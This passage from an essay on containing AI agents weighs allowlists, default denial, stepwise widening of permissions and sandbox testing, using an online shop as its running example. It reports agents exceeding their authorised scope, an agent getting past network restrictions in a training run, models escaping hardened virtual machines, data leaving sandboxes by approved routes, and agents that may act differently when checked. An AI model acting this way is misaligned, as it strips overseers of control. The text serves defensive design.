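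The shop can also satisfy Ashby's law by reducing the number of disturbances. If it checks every address before dispatch, it may hardly need a way to redirect parcels. Langlois connects this to mass production, which reduces variety because workers and machines repeat the same decisions. Standardisation can therefore remove the need for responses that a constraint would take away. A company loses the most usefulness when it restricts an agent without also standardising the agent's surroundings.

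Handing a case to an employee counts as one action, but the employee can respond in many more ways. This matters most for what Langlois calls structural variation, which falls outside any known set of possibilities. A machine can learn to sort square pegs from round ones, but it can't prepare for a bowl of petunias on the assembly line, to use Langlois's example.

Robotics offers some evidence that restricting agents to a short list of actions reduces their performance more as they become more capable. Anthropic found that earlier models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple tools. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports almost the reverse for GPT-6 Astra. It succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two tests when it controlled the movements itself using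 what it saw, but in only 25% of trials on the easier test when it chose from a list of ready-made motions. The list came with text descriptions, so the model may also have had less information, and the gap probably overstates the effect of the list alone.

### Widening access one task at a time

The shop can change its restrictions over time. At first, an employee could approve each replacement the agent proposes. Once the agent's record is good enough, the shop could let it send replacements without approval.

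If an agent handles *n* independent cases without a mistake, its error rate is probably below about 3/*n*, by the same arithmetic that gave 3,000 test cases for the refund agent. Suppose the shop gets 25 complaints a day about damaged items. In 12 days the agent would propose remedies for 300 complaints. If all 300 remedies were right, the error rate would probably be below 1%. A needless replacement costs the shop $30, so the expected loss would be at most 30 cents a case, and the shop could reasonably stop checking each one.

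The same method doesn't work for injuries. Stopping sales by mistake might cost $20,000, so keeping the expected loss to 30 cents would require an error rate below 0.0015%. The shop would need about 200,000 cases without a mistake to confirm that rate, which would take more than 180 years at three cases a day. It would also have to start again with each new model, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. Simulated cases would speed this up, but only to the extent that they resemble real injuries.

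Evidence therefore accumulates fastest for common, low-stakes actions, and the shop can widen access to those first. For rare, high-stakes actions, limiting the damage from a mistake is more practical. The agent could pause sales for an hour, for example, while an employee decides whether to stop them. The supervised record is also weaker evidence if the agent can tell when somebody is checking.

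### Routes that nobody listed

Designers can't list every harmful thing a capable agent might do. An agent with only 20 actions has 3.2 million possible five-action sequences. A person might overlook a dangerous sequence that a better planner would find, much as the boat-racing agent found a lagoon its developers hadn't considered.

Default denial, the rule behind an allowlist, refuses every action that isn't permitted, including actions nobody thought of, so it doesn't require a list of harmful ones. If an agent isn't permitted to reach the payroll database, inventing a new way to do so won't help it, as long as the software that refuses the request works.

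More capable agents may also try fewer forbidden routes. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement, but on only one kind of test. Later that month, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions.

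Default denial protects less when a permitted action is open-ended. We have seen data leave a sandbox through an approved address, and contact with people is even harder to restrict. If the allowlist lets an agent write only to the accounts department, the agent can still write almost anything, and it can achieve whatever it persuades the staff to do. Even without access to payments, it might obtain one by sending a convincing invoice.

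The shop could require fixed message templates, but then the agent couldn't answer an unusual question. A better safeguard may be to limit what one message can do, for instance by having staff confirm any new bank account by telephone. This constrains the payment process rather than the agent, and also works against human fraudsters.

Open systems cause a similar problem. A screen-using agent acts mostly through clicks and keystrokes, and the same click can open a help page or delete a record, depending on what is on the screen. Companies that stop building connectors because agents no longer need them also lose a convenient place to block particular actions. They can recover some control by giving the agent its own account with narrow permissions, though many websites don't offer accounts that can browse but not buy.

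The list of permitted actions is even harder to write for physical machines. A limit on force or speed can keep a humanoid from hitting someone hard, but no list of permitted joint movements can distinguish pouring water into a cup from pouring it onto a laptop. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that agents may soon be able to operate any robot and any device connected to the internet. It also warns that these agents may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most in safety-critical work.

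### When people do the adapting

People have to live or work in an adapted environment, even where it works well. Floridi warned that technologies might "constrain us to adjust to them" because that is the best or only way to make things work.

Langlois describes, for example, how Ford's engineers divided assembly-line production into simple, routine operations. This gave the company more output, but it moved control from workers to engineers and left the workers with the narrow, repetitive jobs that Adam Smith had feared would dull their minds. Amazon's pickers face something similar in warehouses with robots.

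These costs needn't last. Langlois cites Robert Blauner's 1964 study of work in four industries. Workers found car assembly and textile machine-tending less pleasant than a craft such as printing, but this wasn't true of work in chemical plants, where machines had taken over most of the routine tasks and left people with maintenance and problem-solving. The worst jobs may be in partly automated workplaces, where people fill the gaps between machines.

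Standardisation can also take up customers' time. Suppose the online shop replaces its free-text complaint box with a menu of six problems because its agent handles those consistently. If 50 customers a month have some other problem and each spends an extra 20 minutes getting help, together they lose about 17 hours a month. The shop's accounts don't record this lost time, which falls on people whose circumstances are unusual. These customers can switch to another shop if it treats them better, but people who have the same trouble with a tax office can't go elsewhere.

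A more capable agent is an advantage here. If it can understand an ordinary letter, the shop could let customers describe their problems however they like, instead of making them use a menu, and still keep strict limits on refunds. However, free text also gives an attacker more room for prompt injection.

### Observations that would favour each side

Companies and researchers could measure several things as models improve:

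| What to measure | The strategy is weakening if | The strategy is holding if |
|---|---|---|
| How agents reach important systems | Companies abandon limited interfaces and let agents use employees' accounts | Payments and deletions still pass through limits that agents can't change |
| Tasks lost to the same restriction | Each new model loses more than the last | The loss stays small or shrinks |
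| Escapes from the same sandbox | Stronger models keep finding ways out after repairs | Repairs also stop later models |
| How harm happens in reported incidents | Most harm comes through messages and other actions the agent needs | Most harm comes through access the agent didn't need |
| Time that people spend adapting | Customers and workers lose more time than the limits are worth | Agents handle ordinary language and irregular cases within the same limits |

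There is some evidence on both sides. In the strategy's favour, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan in advance, reduced the number of tasks completed by less for the strongest models than for the average model. But OpenAI's strongest models found ways out of hardened virtual machines. A fairer test of sandboxes would give successive models the same sandbox and time limit, repair each hole they found, and check whether the next model could still get out.
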